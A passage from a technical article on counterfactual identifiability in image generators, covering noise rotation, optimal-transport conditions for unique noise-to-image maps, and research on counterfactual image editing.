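As with the replayed Wikipedia texts, a baseline from fresh noise would help, since two pictures of a bus on a street may score fairly high even when they are generated from different noise.

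Wang and colleagues also measured how well each retrained model could remove noise from the original picture. This measure doesn't require the original noise, so it describes the retrained model rather than what that model would have produced in place of that picture. The effect was again larger for the chosen photographs than for random ones.

The results only seem to conflict with those of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, whose networks produced nearly the same faces without sharing any training images. Two random halves of a large collection have almost the same mix of subjects. Removing the 500 photographs closest to a picture of a bus changes that mix, because it removes many of the buses.

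### Rotating the noise

The array of starting noise has a symmetry that the Gumbel noise for text lacks. Because its values are independent draws from the same normal distribution, rotating the array gives another, equally likely array. A program could therefore rotate the noise before passing it to the changed model without affecting the distribution of that model's pictures.

In the two-pixel example, a quarter turn changes the noise values from 1.5 and 0.5 to −0.5 and 1.5. The changed model produces brightnesses of 115 and 135 instead of 135 and 125, so the first pixel is now the darker one. Over many draws, however, each pixel still has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10, so no collection of outputs can show whether the program rotated the noise.

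Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) prove a general version of this in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*. They consider an outcome that depends on a cause and on noise with two or more dimensions, and rotate the noise for only some values of the cause. This changes the counterfactuals but not the observed data. Their argument also covers changes to a model if we treat the choice between the original and changed model as the cause. The rotation must then apply to only one of the two models, because the same rotation in both would cancel out when we recover the noise and reuse it.

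A real image has thousands of noise values, and randomly rotating that many values almost always gives an array nearly uncorrelated with the original noise. The resulting "counterfactual" would resemble the original image no more than a fresh sample does.

Separately trained models can use noise in different ways in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, and found that two networks trained on the same images rarely turned the same noise into similar pictures. The group infers that the networks had not learned the distribution of the images properly. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the tests, because the rotation argument shows that two networks could both learn the distribution perfectly and still pair noise with pictures differently.

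Deterministic diffusion samplers don't have this freedom, because the ideal prediction at every step depends only on the distribution of the training images and on how the program mixes in noise. Two perfectly trained models would therefore follow the same path from the same noise. This explains why separately trained models agree, but it doesn't prove that their pairing gives the right counterfactuals. The sampler, like the Gumbel-max rule, is a fixed rule that turns distributions into a pairing, and other rules would fit the outputs equally well.

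Using the same noise without a rotation still seems the natural choice for a lightly edited model. This is what happens when someone runs both models with the same seed. If the edit has no effect, every picture stays the same, whereas a rotation would make the edit appear to change almost every picture.

### When the pairing is identifiable

Some researchers have looked for conditions that single out one pairing. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study invertible models, in which the outcome and its causes together determine the noise. They show that two such models give the same counterfactuals only if the same conversion translates one model's noise into the other's for every value of the cause. A rotation applied at only one value of the cause breaks this condition.

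If the outcome is a single number and the noise is independent of the cause, assuming that more noise always means a higher outcome is enough to answer the counterfactual question. An outcome at the 90th percentile then stays at the 90th percentile when the cause changes. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues could not extend this assumption to outcomes with several dimensions, such as images, because these have no obvious order from low to high.

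De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, propose a replacement condition that selects, from all the maps from noise to images that give the right distribution, the one that minimises the average squared distance between each noise array and its image. Under certain smoothness assumptions there is only one such map, so the counterfactuals are identifiable. Rotating the noise first would increase the distance. In the two-pixel example, the condition selects 135 and 125.

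De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on a problem with known answers, in which a model is given one point on an ellipse and must predict where the point would lie at other angles. The average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier invertible model under the same conditions. An ordinary flow model without the distance condition also did well, with an error of 2.3% when it took enough steps. The proof assumes that the true process minimises the distance, which output data can't confirm, and they say computing such maps for large problems remains difficult.

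If no such condition seems justified, one can measure how much the answer could vary. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman train a second model to fit the data as well as the first while disagreeing with its counterfactuals as much as possible. In a two-dimensional test, the two models' counterfactuals could differ by about as much as the true counterfactuals differed from the original outcomes, so the data alone constrained the answers for individual cases very little.

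### Editing what a picture shows

"Counterfactual image editing" usually refers to a different problem, such as predicting how the person in a photograph would look if they were older. The answer depends on how age affects hair and skin, so the unknown mechanism is in the world rather than in a program.

*Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) proves that pictures and their labels almost never determine the answer to a counterfactual question, and that adding a diagram of which features influence which is still not enough. In one example, 20% of younger people and 40% of older people have grey hair. Two causal models match these figures and share the same diagram. The probability that a younger person without grey hair would have grey hair if they were older is 40% in one model and 25% in the other. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds allow any probability from 25% to 50%.

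Pan and Bareinboim therefore ask users to name the features they care about, and require edited pictures to keep those features within such bounds. Most editing tools have no comparable safeguard. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) notes that text-to-image editing typically relies on inversion and does not explicitly model how features affect each other. If most of the older people in the training data were men, an edit that makes a woman look older might also make her look male.

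Methods also differ in what they keep fixed. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) recover both the picture's noise and a description of its high-level content, to help preserve the person's identity. They find a trade-off between preserving identity and making the requested change faithfully.

The usual test of an edit is whether a classifier detects the requested feature in the new picture. Vishnubhatla and colleagues prove that this test can't distinguish two methods that both produce every requested feature exactly, even if one method's picture shows the same person and the other's shows a stranger.
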